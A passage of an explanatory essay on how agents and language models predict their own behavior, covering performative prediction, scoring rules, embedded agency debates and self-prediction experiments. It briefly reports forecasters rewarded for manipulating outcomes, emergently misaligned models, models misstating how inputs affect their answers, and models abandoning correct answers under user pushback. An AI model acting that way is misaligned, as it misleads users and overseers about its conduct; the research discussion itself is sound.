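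Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, found that the problem is PPAD-complete if every number must be right to within any fixed error below 1/6, and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 up. Deligkas and colleagues had previously shown hardness only up to 0.1. If more than a fifth of the components may fail completely, the problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed error above zero. But an OpenAI preprint from October 2026 reports a proof that the problem remains PPAD-hard for some positive error and some positive share of failed components.

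These results concern the worst case. A robot may find a consistent set of forecasts quickly if they depend on one another in only a few places, and its designers can limit the number of these circular dependencies.

### Predicting, observing and predicting again

An agent can also try to reach a fixed point by trial and error, using each observed result as its next forecast. This works for the pollster whose candidate loses a quarter of a point for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The first four forecasts are 60, 57.5, 58.1 and 57.97, and they converge on 58.

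Using each observed probability as the next forecast fails for the milder contrarian, which acts with probability f(p) = 1 − p after a forecast of p. The correct forecast is 1/2, but an agent that starts at 0.9 observes 0.1, forecasts 0.1, observes 0.9, and alternates between the two forever. With a slightly weaker reaction, such as f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, the forecasts converge to 1/2. The first four are 0.9, 0.18, 0.756 and about 0.295. Each is 80 percent as far from 1/2 as the one before, and after ten rounds the distance is about 0.04.

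Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalized this condition to machine-learning models that influence the data they later learn from, as when a lender's predictions affect who can repay. The developer trains a model, releases it, collects data on how people react, and retrains. The model is stable if retraining no longer changes it. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) summarizes the theorem, retraining converges to a unique stable model if

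ε < γ/β.

ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function (the measure of the model's errors), and β limits how fast its slope changes. A given shift in the data moves the best model less when the curvature is sharper. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.8, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes at most 21 rounds, and if it is 0.99, at most 459. For a single probability and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The milder contrarian doesn't meet it, because its ε is exactly 1.

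If outcomes change abruptly in response to small changes in the prediction, there may be no stable model. In a toy example by Perdomo and colleagues, repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, although a constant forecast of 1/2 would have the smallest error.

Using older data can help. Averaging the contrarian's last two results, 0.1 and 0.9, immediately gives the correct forecast of 0.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) introduces methods that combine data from earlier rounds, and proves that they converge for a broader class of problems and can converge faster than the best possible rate for ordinary retraining.

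But no such improvement is likely to work efficiently in general. Retraining converges quickly when the strength of the reaction, measured by a number ρ, is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. Halving the interval still works for a single forecast at any ρ, because the problem is hard only when many quantities affect one another.

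An agent facing a one-time decision has no practice rounds, so it has to simulate its reaction to each forecast. This may take as long as making the decision.

### Choosing among correct forecasts

Suppose a robot decides whether to charge by drawing three random samples from its own forecast. If the forecast of charging is p, each sample is a yes with probability p, and the robot charges if at least two of the three are. Its actual probability of charging is then

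f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 are all correct. Accuracy therefore can't determine whether the robot charges every night, never, or half the time.

Trial and error does pick one consistent prediction, but which one depends on where it starts. From 0.51, the forecasts climb to 0.999 in 12 rounds, and from 0.49 they fall to 0.001. They stay at 1/2 only if they start at exactly 1/2. Similarly, the reflective oracle that the known search algorithm finds depends on the order in which the algorithm tries candidates.

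The expected squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 1/2 and 0 for forecasts of 0 and 1, so scoring for accuracy favors a predictable future but doesn't separate always charging from never charging. If the designer adds a small bonus for every night the robot charges, a forecast of 1 becomes the unique best choice. The bonus affects which forecast scores best only because the forecast influences whether the robot charges, so the scoring rule now also selects what the robot does.

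The standard theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes John McCarthy stating this assumption in 1956. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that without it, strictly proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the outcome, and constructs a simple class of rules that doesn't. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is bounded, some scoring rules make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a correct one. No scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

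A forecaster with no incentive to misreport still has several honest answers to choose from. When an agent predicts itself, choosing one amounts to making the decision, so the agent needs a preference about charging as well as a standard of accuracy.

### Forecasting a decision before it is made

A forecast is of little use to a planner if it arrives after the decision. Lloyd builds on the work of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to derive a limit on how quickly decisions can be predicted. The proof uses a table of each decision-maker's answer to each yes-or-no problem, with a row for each decision-maker and a column for each problem. Every decision-maker has T steps, and failing to answer in that time counts as no. Suppose some method could work out any entry within T steps. Then a decision-maker could use it to find the entries on the diagonal, where decision-maker number k faces problem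 number k, and give the opposite answers. But this decision-maker has its own row in the table, and where that row meets the diagonal, its answer would have to be the opposite of itself. This is a contradiction, so no method can work out every entry within T steps.

The general result behind this argument is the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve some problems in a given time that they can't solve in substantially less. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) notes that the theorem is close to tight, since it only rules out simulating n²-step programs in significantly fewer than n² steps. The theorem also doesn't prevent a faster agent from predicting a slower one. But an agent has no faster computer to run itself on, so if it can only predict its decision by simulating a million steps of its own deliberation, predicting saves no time over deliberating.

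Lloyd concludes that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much computation as making it. The proof doesn't support this, because it shows only that a fully general method must be slow for some decisions. Lloyd's own example points the other way. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu at length and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos, as Lloyd's wife knew in advance. Predicting that order took a memory of earlier lunches and no simulation. (A coarse-grained description of the agent can provide a similar shortcut.)

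For any single decision, some program simply prints the right answer. The difficulty, as Lu observes of decision problems generally, is selecting the right program for every case. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that any machine able to reproduce every program's output must simulate most programs step by step, however much time it has. They couldn't settle the conjecture, and they note that which programs need step-by-step simulation may depend on the predictor. An agent's decision could then be laborious for most predictors to compute but easy for a few.

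Allowing errors weakens the speed limit only under some ways of counting them. Lloyd's argument needs a contradiction at only one entry in his table, so it rules out only perfect prediction. But a contrarian can contradict the prediction on every problem by running the fast method on its own code and the problem, then giving the opposite answer. If the method takes half of the available time, the contrarian has time to finish, and every prediction about it is wrong. So no fast deterministic method can guarantee even 1 percent accuracy on each decision-maker.

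Tossing coins can raise the chance of a correct prediction to at most 1/2. If the method outputs yes with probability r, and the contrarian runs it again with fresh coin tosses and does the opposite, then the contrarian outputs yes with probability 1 − r. The prediction is therefore right with probability 2r(1 − r), which is never more than 1/2.

The limit is much weaker if the errors are allowed to fall on only a few decision-makers. A fast method could then be wrong about every contrarian and still have a low overall error rate, if contrarians are rare. Lloyd discusses errors only for decisions without a deadline, where every method must sometimes fail but better methods can fail less often. If a delivery robot doesn't deliberately defy its forecasts, it may never be among the failures.

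## Whether self-reference is a separate problem from limited size

Much of the difficulty of self-prediction would disappear if an agent had unlimited time and memory, but researchers on embedded agency disagree about whether self-reference would still be a problem. Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) treats self-reference mostly as a consequence of having to describe a large world with a small map. Abram Demski disputed this in the comments, and he and Wentworth then argued about what a theory of embedded agents should explain first.

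### A road that depends on its map

In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant present size and self-reference as different obstacles. An agent too small to hold an exact model may still find a good approximation. But self-reference sometimes makes an accurate map impossible, not just impractical, because "different maps create different worlds."

Their example is the road whose builders set out to disprove the map. Suppose the road can pass a hill on the east or the west. The number of accurate maps depends on what the builders do with the map:

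| Builders | If the map shows east | If the map shows west | Accurate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the map and build east | East | East | One |
| Follow the map | East | West | Two |
| Disprove the map | West | East | None |

One bit is enough to record which side the road takes, so the mapmaker isn't short of space.

The middle row also has a problem if the eastern slope is prone to landslides, because a map that shows the road there will be accurate but will put the road in danger. Demski told Wentworth that mapmakers have to consider such effects to avoid catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies.

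### Abstraction first

Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean throwing away information while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of a system reliably. A street map of New York leaves out potholes and water mains, but we can still use it to estimate distances. Any map smaller than its territory has to leave something out, unless the territory is so regular that a short description captures all of it. So Wentworth first wants a theory of which questions we can answer with a given map, and how small a map can be if we need to answer a given set of questions with it.

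Wentworth calls one form of self-reference, in which a map's predictions change the territory in ways that make them false, the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world-models. For example, a troll in New York's transportation department could check Google's traffic map and close roads to make it as inaccurate as possible. Drivers can have a similar effect unintentionally by crowding onto the route that the map recommends. Wentworth suggests that Google randomize, sending different drivers along different routes until the predictions reach a Nash equilibrium. Defining this game requires a criterion for a good map, which he expects to come from the theory of maps that don't affect their territory.

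Randomizing should work better against the drivers than against the troll. Each driver sees one recommendation and controls one car. The troll can wait until the map is public and then close a road that the map shows as clear.

Demski replied that we probably can't reuse the measure of a map's accuracy that works without self-reference, because self-reference adds problems resembling wireheading, where an agent raises its score by tampering with what the score measures. Squared error has this problem, since an incorrect forecast can score better by making the event easier to predict. Another measure might carry over, but we would have to test it on self-referential cases.

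### What kind of thing a belief is

Demski's larger worry was that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief has to be. If nothing in the world reacts to our beliefs, we can reasonably treat statements as simply true or false. Reflective oracles handle self-reference with probabilities instead, but Demski doubted that this was obviously right. A probability that expresses ignorance might be fundamentally different from one that an agent adopts because any definite belief would make itself false.

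If a forecast gives rain a probability of 1/2, a better barometer might justify raising it to 0.9. But the threshold machine acts only when the forecast of its own action is below 1/2, so moving that forecast from 1/2 in either direction makes it less accurate. An observer whom the machine doesn't consult can still be certain that the machine won't act when its forecast is 1/2.

Demski also called reflective oracles "basically unrealistic." Agents that use them need unlimited processing power, as he and Garrabrant acknowledge in their essay. Logical inductors are computable, but in 2019 he thought they still lacked good properties for making decisions. nostalgebraist, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, goes further, arguing that taking embeddedness seriously will make idealizations such as AIXI irrelevant or useless. These complaints are about resources. An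 agent with a reflective oracle can already reason consistently about a world that contains it, so solving self-reference can leave the problem of limited size unsolved.

Wentworth did not want to rely on such oracles either, because he wanted a theory of abstraction to be computable and to avoid proofs that show something exists without giving a way to find it. But he was more confident than Demski that beliefs would still look like probabilities. He thought the field lacked an interpretation of probability that covers both uncertainty and the randomness in games, and that studying how information is discarded would lead to one.

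His evidence was a puzzle about dice. Someone rolls a 3 and a 5 and wants to forget the sum but remember as much else as possible. Remembering the difference between the dice doesn't work in general, because a difference of 5 can only come from a 6 and a 1, which reveals the sum. Another commenter proposed a solution that Wentworth accepted with a small correction. For each of the ten other possible sums, the person picks a random pair of numbers with that sum. They add the real pair to the list and forget which one it was. They then give each of the 11 pairs the probability that its sum had before the roll. The list provides no information about the sum, but it reduces the uncertainty about the roll from about 5.2 bits to 3.3.

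So forgetting can require randomness even when nothing refers to itself. But the random pairs are there to hide information, while a reflective oracle randomizes because no definite answer would be consistent, so the puzzle doesn't show that one theory will cover both.

Demski allowed that work on abstraction might produce a good account of self-reference as a by-product, and gave two precedents. One was logical induction, which required leaving Bayesian reasoning behind. The other was the work of the philosopher Hartry Field, who developed a logic of vagueness for the paradox of the heap and ended up with a theory of self-referential truth, but had to give up classical logic. Demski preferred to consider self-reference from the start, because many tempting simplifications are available only when it is absent.

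### One decision or many

Demski also expected standard game theory to need replacing, because it describes equilibria without explaining how a reasoner finds one. Some equilibria attract learners from a wide range of starting points, some attract none, and some learning processes cycle. For the robot that bases its decision on three samples from its own forecast, 1/2 is a correct forecast, but trial and error moves the forecast away from it.

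Wentworth didn't see how a theory of gradual improvement could fit embedded agents. He pictured the universe as a giant circuit and the simplest agent as a small piece of it: "info in, finite optimizer circuit, one single decision out." Demski said an agent is more like a flow through a fluid. An agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs may get any particular decision wrong, so a theory of rationality can only require it to improve over time. He also doubted that agents arise without some learning process.

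Wentworth accepted most of this but still wanted to start with one-shot agents. He argued that people could see that cats pursue goals, and could work out some of what cats want, long before anyone knew about evolution. He added that without an account of what an effective agent is, a theory of learning would lack a definition of what learning is supposed to produce.

Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try. He also pointed out that Wentworth's own analysis of a single-celled organism compared it to gradient descent, a method of improving by small steps, rather than to an expected utility maximizer. He thought easy discoveries were more likely in learning, because researchers had studied static decisions much more.

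But he conceded that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems, and that he had sometimes called one-shot rationality the hard case himself. The concession matters for self-prediction because a long-run guarantee doesn't help a robot that has to plan today's route. However, Wentworth didn't yet have a theory of one-shot agents.

By the end of the exchange, Demski and Wentworth disagreed more about the order of research than about whether self-reference matters. Demski encouraged Wentworth to continue with static abstraction if it was producing results, though he suspected that real disagreements remained.

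Wentworth did continue, and in a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 15), he still planned to understand agency through "natural abstractions." He later wrote *Natural Latents* with David Lorell. A natural latent is roughly a summary, such as the temperature of a gas, that we can work out from different parts of a system and that accounts for what those parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell study when agents that describe the world differently can still share such summaries. In an earlier version, the summaries could be partly random, which weakened the guarantees. The two researchers have since proved that whenever a random summary exists, a deterministic one does too.

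Garrabrant took a different approach with finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for reasoning about causes and time that he discusses in AXRP's episode 9 (2021). The host introduces it with a chess game in which a player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which then influences the opponent's. The framework is meant to describe such dependencies without treating "belief" or "agency" as basic concepts.

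### The agent as a black box

Similar questions came up in the comments on adamShimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020). In the post, adamShimi had argued that a model of the world can't be exact because it would need to represent itself, that representation would need to represent itself too, and so on without end.

Vladimir Nesov objected that this sounds like an argument against quines, which are programs that print their own complete text. He also denied that an agent's exact description must be shorter than that of the world it is part of. Suppose A and A′ are programs that always behave alike, and the world is a 5,000-line program containing A′, which has 1,000 lines. A′ is too short to contain the world's full text, but A may be a longer program that does contain it. An agent that thinks of itself as A can then have an exact description of its world.

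This doesn't affect the argument about counting switches, which concerns an agent's record of the world's present state. Nesov granted that the argument makes some sense for a model that includes every detail. Demski and Garrabrant also acknowledge in their MIRI essay that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the exact starting conditions, but be able to calculate the consequences only very roughly. Limited size therefore restricts what an agent can store about the present and what it can calculate, but doesn't always rule out an exact description.

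In the same discussion, Wentworth argued that self-reference appears when an agent compresses the universe into a model small enough to hold, because that model has to include the agent and therefore the model itself. This reverses the usual picture, since he held that the physical universe contains no self-reference and is only a network of causes and effects without loops. Wentworth would write the model as a kind of quine and expand it only as far as a particular question requires. But he acknowledged that for questions about the best action, it is unclear how to do this with an algorithm that is both correct and certain to halt.

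adamShimi asked why the model has to contain itself at all, since an agent could appear in its own model as a black box. Wentworth replied that the agent would still need a functional self-model, which relates its inputs to its outputs, to predict anything that it might affect. He also didn't want to declare the inside of the box off limits. An agent that sees a scan of its own brain should be able to learn something from it.

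A black-box self-model saves a lot of space, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. The contrarian machine's functional self-model fits on one line: "If the forecast is 0, output 1, and if it is 1, output 0." This model is complete and correct, but no forecast of 0 or 1 is consistent with it.

### Two maps of the same size

We can test both positions on a town with two bridges and 1,000 drivers. Every morning, 450 drivers take the north bridge and 350 take the south bridge, whatever the traffic map shows. The other 200 check the map and take whichever bridge it shows as quieter.

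The first map contains one bit, which bridge will be busier, and it is wrong whichever bridge it shows. If it shows the north bridge, the 200 readers take the south bridge, which is then busier by 550 cars to 450. If it shows the south bridge, they take the north bridge, which is then busier by 650 to 350.

The second map also contains one bit, whether each bridge will carry at least 300 cars. The answer is yes whichever bridges the 200 readers choose, because the north bridge always gets at least 450 cars and the south bridge at least 350.

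Both maps leave out almost everything about the traffic, so coarseness can't explain why only the first one fails. Adding detail to the first map wouldn't help. If it forecast the exact number of cars on the north bridge, any forecast above 500 would result in 450 cars, and any forecast below 500 would result in 650. A forecast of 500 would come true only if exactly 50 readers happened to go north. The second map can still be wrong, for example if a flood closes a bridge, but a larger map that included the river's level might prevent that error. The problems of self-reference and limited size can therefore each occur without the other, as Demski and Garrabrant hold.

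But Wentworth's approach also does well here. He wants to know which questions we can reliably answer with a map. If we count the readers as part of the territory, a theory that settled this would rule out the first map's question and keep the second's. However, finding good questions may take a lot of computation. One commenter recalled results in game theory showing that finding a nearly optimal abstraction of a game can take at least as much computation as solving the whole game.

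Wentworth's randomized recommendations work too. If the map sends each reader south with probability 3/4, about 50 of them go north, and each bridge carries about 500 cars. The mapmaker still can't predict which bridge will be busier, but a prediction that the two totals will be within 40 cars of each other will be right on more than 99 percent of days.

A traffic agency can choose to publish that forecast instead. But a delivery robot that has to know which bridge it will take can't always switch to a question whose answer doesn't depend on its own reaction. To find out which details it can safely ignore, it has to consider how it would respond to each forecast, which is the self-reference that Wentworth hoped to postpone.

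## How well existing agents predict themselves

People and language models often mispredict their own behavior, but these errors don't by themselves show that a theorem rules out accurate self-prediction. An agent that lacks information about itself should predict better when it gets more, and a biased agent should err mostly in one direction. When an agent's forecast leads it to do something other than what it predicted, the errors persist however much the agent learns, and they disappear if the forecast can't influence what it does.

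### Flowers for charity

People typically believe that they are kinder and more generous than their peers. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether this is because people overrate themselves or underrate others. In one study, 83 percent of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale, while the students' average prediction for their peers was 56 percent. When the sale took place, 43 percent of the students bought one.

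The students therefore overestimated their peers by 13 percentage points and themselves by 40. At least 40 percent of them must have been wrong about themselves. If they had all predicted that they wouldn't buy a flower, 43 percent would have been wrong, which is only slightly above that minimum.

An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that people also think they are more likely than their peers to vote and to cooperate with a partner in an experiment. It concludes that people generally predict their peers' behavior more accurately than their own.

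This looks like bias, because nothing about the sale made a correct forecast impossible. If every student had been a contrarian, only the 17 percent who expected not to buy a flower would have bought one. The students could also have forecast better with information they already had, by assuming they were about as generous as they thought their peers were.

### Two models, one record

Much of the later research on language models builds on a comparison that Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its answer would be if it had to continue a certain list of animals, then gave it the list in a separate conversation to check. They then trained the model on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, and trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behavior. If the record contains everything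 useful for predicting that behavior, the two models should predict it equally well.

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. On new sets of prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. More examples of Llama's behavior wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama hardly rose after 10,000 examples.

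Before this training, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 32.6 percent of the time, about as often as it would have by always guessing the most common answer. Much of its error therefore came from missing information that training could supply.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulation. Asked for the second character of its answer, it would work out internally how the answer begins, then read off that character. This would explain why the models failed at questions about long answers, such as what the main character would be called in a story they wrote. A model writes a story one word at a time, and it can't run through the whole story in the moment before it gives its prediction.

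Of the errors in these studies, this one most resembles a theoretical limit, the computation needed to predict a process that has no shortcut. But the failure doesn't prove that there is no shortcut, and Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues found a partial one in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026). They asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning step by step, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it did reason that way. These predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than were the answers it gave when asked to choose immediately.

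### Access or resemblance

Llama may have predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did only because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama. Similarly, people can often predict what an identical twin will do without access to the twin's thoughts.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this explanation with 21 models, some of which differed only in the random starting point of their training. Song and colleagues asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to those sentences. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. This shows that when a model predicts itself better than a dissimilar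 model does, that is weak evidence of special access. It doesn't overturn the 2024 result, because the models weren't trained in self-prediction.

Two studies from 2026 report a self-advantage in models without such training. Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted their own behavior better on average than other models did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that observers predicted a model better when given its own explanations of its answers than when given explanations by models from other families. Neither study compared models as alike as Song's near-twins.

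Whether this counts as introspection is disputed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model that simulates its next output has access that outsiders lack, but need not represent its own internal states as such. The distinction matters little to an agent that only needs to plan, because it is always its own closest match and can use that resemblance either way.

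Evidence conflicts on whether a model can tell what influenced its answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added lines such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether and how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, up from 8.9 percent before training. Llama, trained on the same data, was exactly right 58.1 percent of the time. Because the training changed Qwen, it was predicting the answers of an earlier version of itself.

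Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated the comparison with nearly the same pair of models and found that neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Their questions were far more varied because they came mostly from real conversations with users. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min," but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b."

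Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from Li's. A model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the other model's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are varied. Binder and colleagues had already found one case without an advantage. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to hints or objections 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. So far, models have clearly predicted themselves better than equally informed outsiders only on some narrow kinds of question.

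More capable models also make simple mistakes about themselves. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a math problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change their answers, both models said no. Anyone with access to the models could have checked this by running the problem a few times with and without the statement.

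A model may be unable to predict some facts about itself simply because its network has no direct access to them. One example is its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a 2026 finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models. The software normally applies this setting after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network has to infer it from the resulting text, as an outsider would.

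### Habits

A planner often needs to know how it tends to behave, not just what its next word will be. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge in 12 models on nine sets of tasks. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objects, and asked the model to predict these rates. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

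| What the model had to predict, with the exact test questions in front of it | Average correlation with its behavior |
|---|---|
| Its own behavior | 0.24 |
| The behavior of "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Average of the other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error, so asking about the model itself brought no measurable improvement. Randomness in the models' behavior doesn't explain the low scores. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the score a perfect predictor would get despite that randomness, and the typical self-prediction reached only 27 percent of it. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement.

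The models also shared the students' bias. Given only a description of a situation, they estimated that they would do something harmful 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. Rewording the question wouldn't shrink a contradiction, because a contradiction depends on what the forecast causes, not on whom it mentions.

Other studies are more encouraging about habits that a model recently acquired through training. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) found that models could report how much weight they had learned to give different considerations in a decision. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through training described themselves as more harmful, and these descriptions shifted back after corrective training. A strong, general habit may be easier to report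 than the differences between situations that Blandfort and Pawar asked about.

Predicting single answers and predicting habits also seem to be separate skills. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B much as the 2024 study did, its accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its described and actual habits only went from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the computation that predicts a model's next answer is already forming that answer, whereas no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations.

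Self-AIXI, the theoretical agent with a model of its own policy, learns such rates from its record of past actions. Real models also benefit from a record. Showing them their measured behavior in other situations raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. But a separate model that read the same record reached 0.28, so the benefit came from the record and not from being the model it described. Giving an agent a log of its behavior, and perhaps a second model to read the log, might therefore produce a better policy-level self-model than relying on introspection.

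### Training that moves the target

Teaching a model about its behavior can change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, then measured that behavior again. Llama's behavior had shifted about five times as far as that of Gemma 4, which nearly reached a fixed point in one round.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations of itself can sometimes stay accurate as its behavior changes. They trained models to explain the behavior of an earlier version of themselves, while a second part of the training kept their behavior close to the original, though it still drifted a little. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the models' explanations fitted the new behavior 79, 82 and 63 percent of the time in three sets of tasks, even though all the training examples described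 the old behavior. Without the second part of the training, behavior drifted further and the explanations fitted the old version better.

Here the training changes the behavior. Unlike a contrarian machine, the model doesn't react to a forecast of what it will do.

### Showing an agent its own forecast

None of these experiments shows a language model its own forecast before it acts, and no such test seems to have been published. Binder and colleagues measured behavior in a separate conversation, and Blandfort and Pawar assume that asking a model about its behavior doesn't affect it. The results, including Qwen's 83.4 percent and Llama's 48.5 percent, therefore can't confirm or refute a diagonal argument, which concerns machines that do the opposite of what was forecast. They also don't test the theorems about size, since nobody asked a model for a complete description of its state.

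Asking people to predict their behavior can change it, which psychologists call the mere-measurement effect. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Steven Sherman, about 48 percent of people asked by phone predicted that they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. When the charity later called them, 31 percent agreed. Among people who hadn't made a prediction, only 4 percent did. Making the forecast moved people's behavior toward it, so the forecast was 17 points too high for those who made it but would have been 44 points too high for the others.

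A similar test would be easy to run on a language model. An experimenter could ask the model to forecast its behavior on a task, include the forecast in the task prompt, and compare the results with runs that leave it out. If the prompt also told the model to do the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast, a model that followed the instruction would make the forecast wrong every time. Without that instruction, the forecast might come true more often, as it did for Sherman's volunteers.
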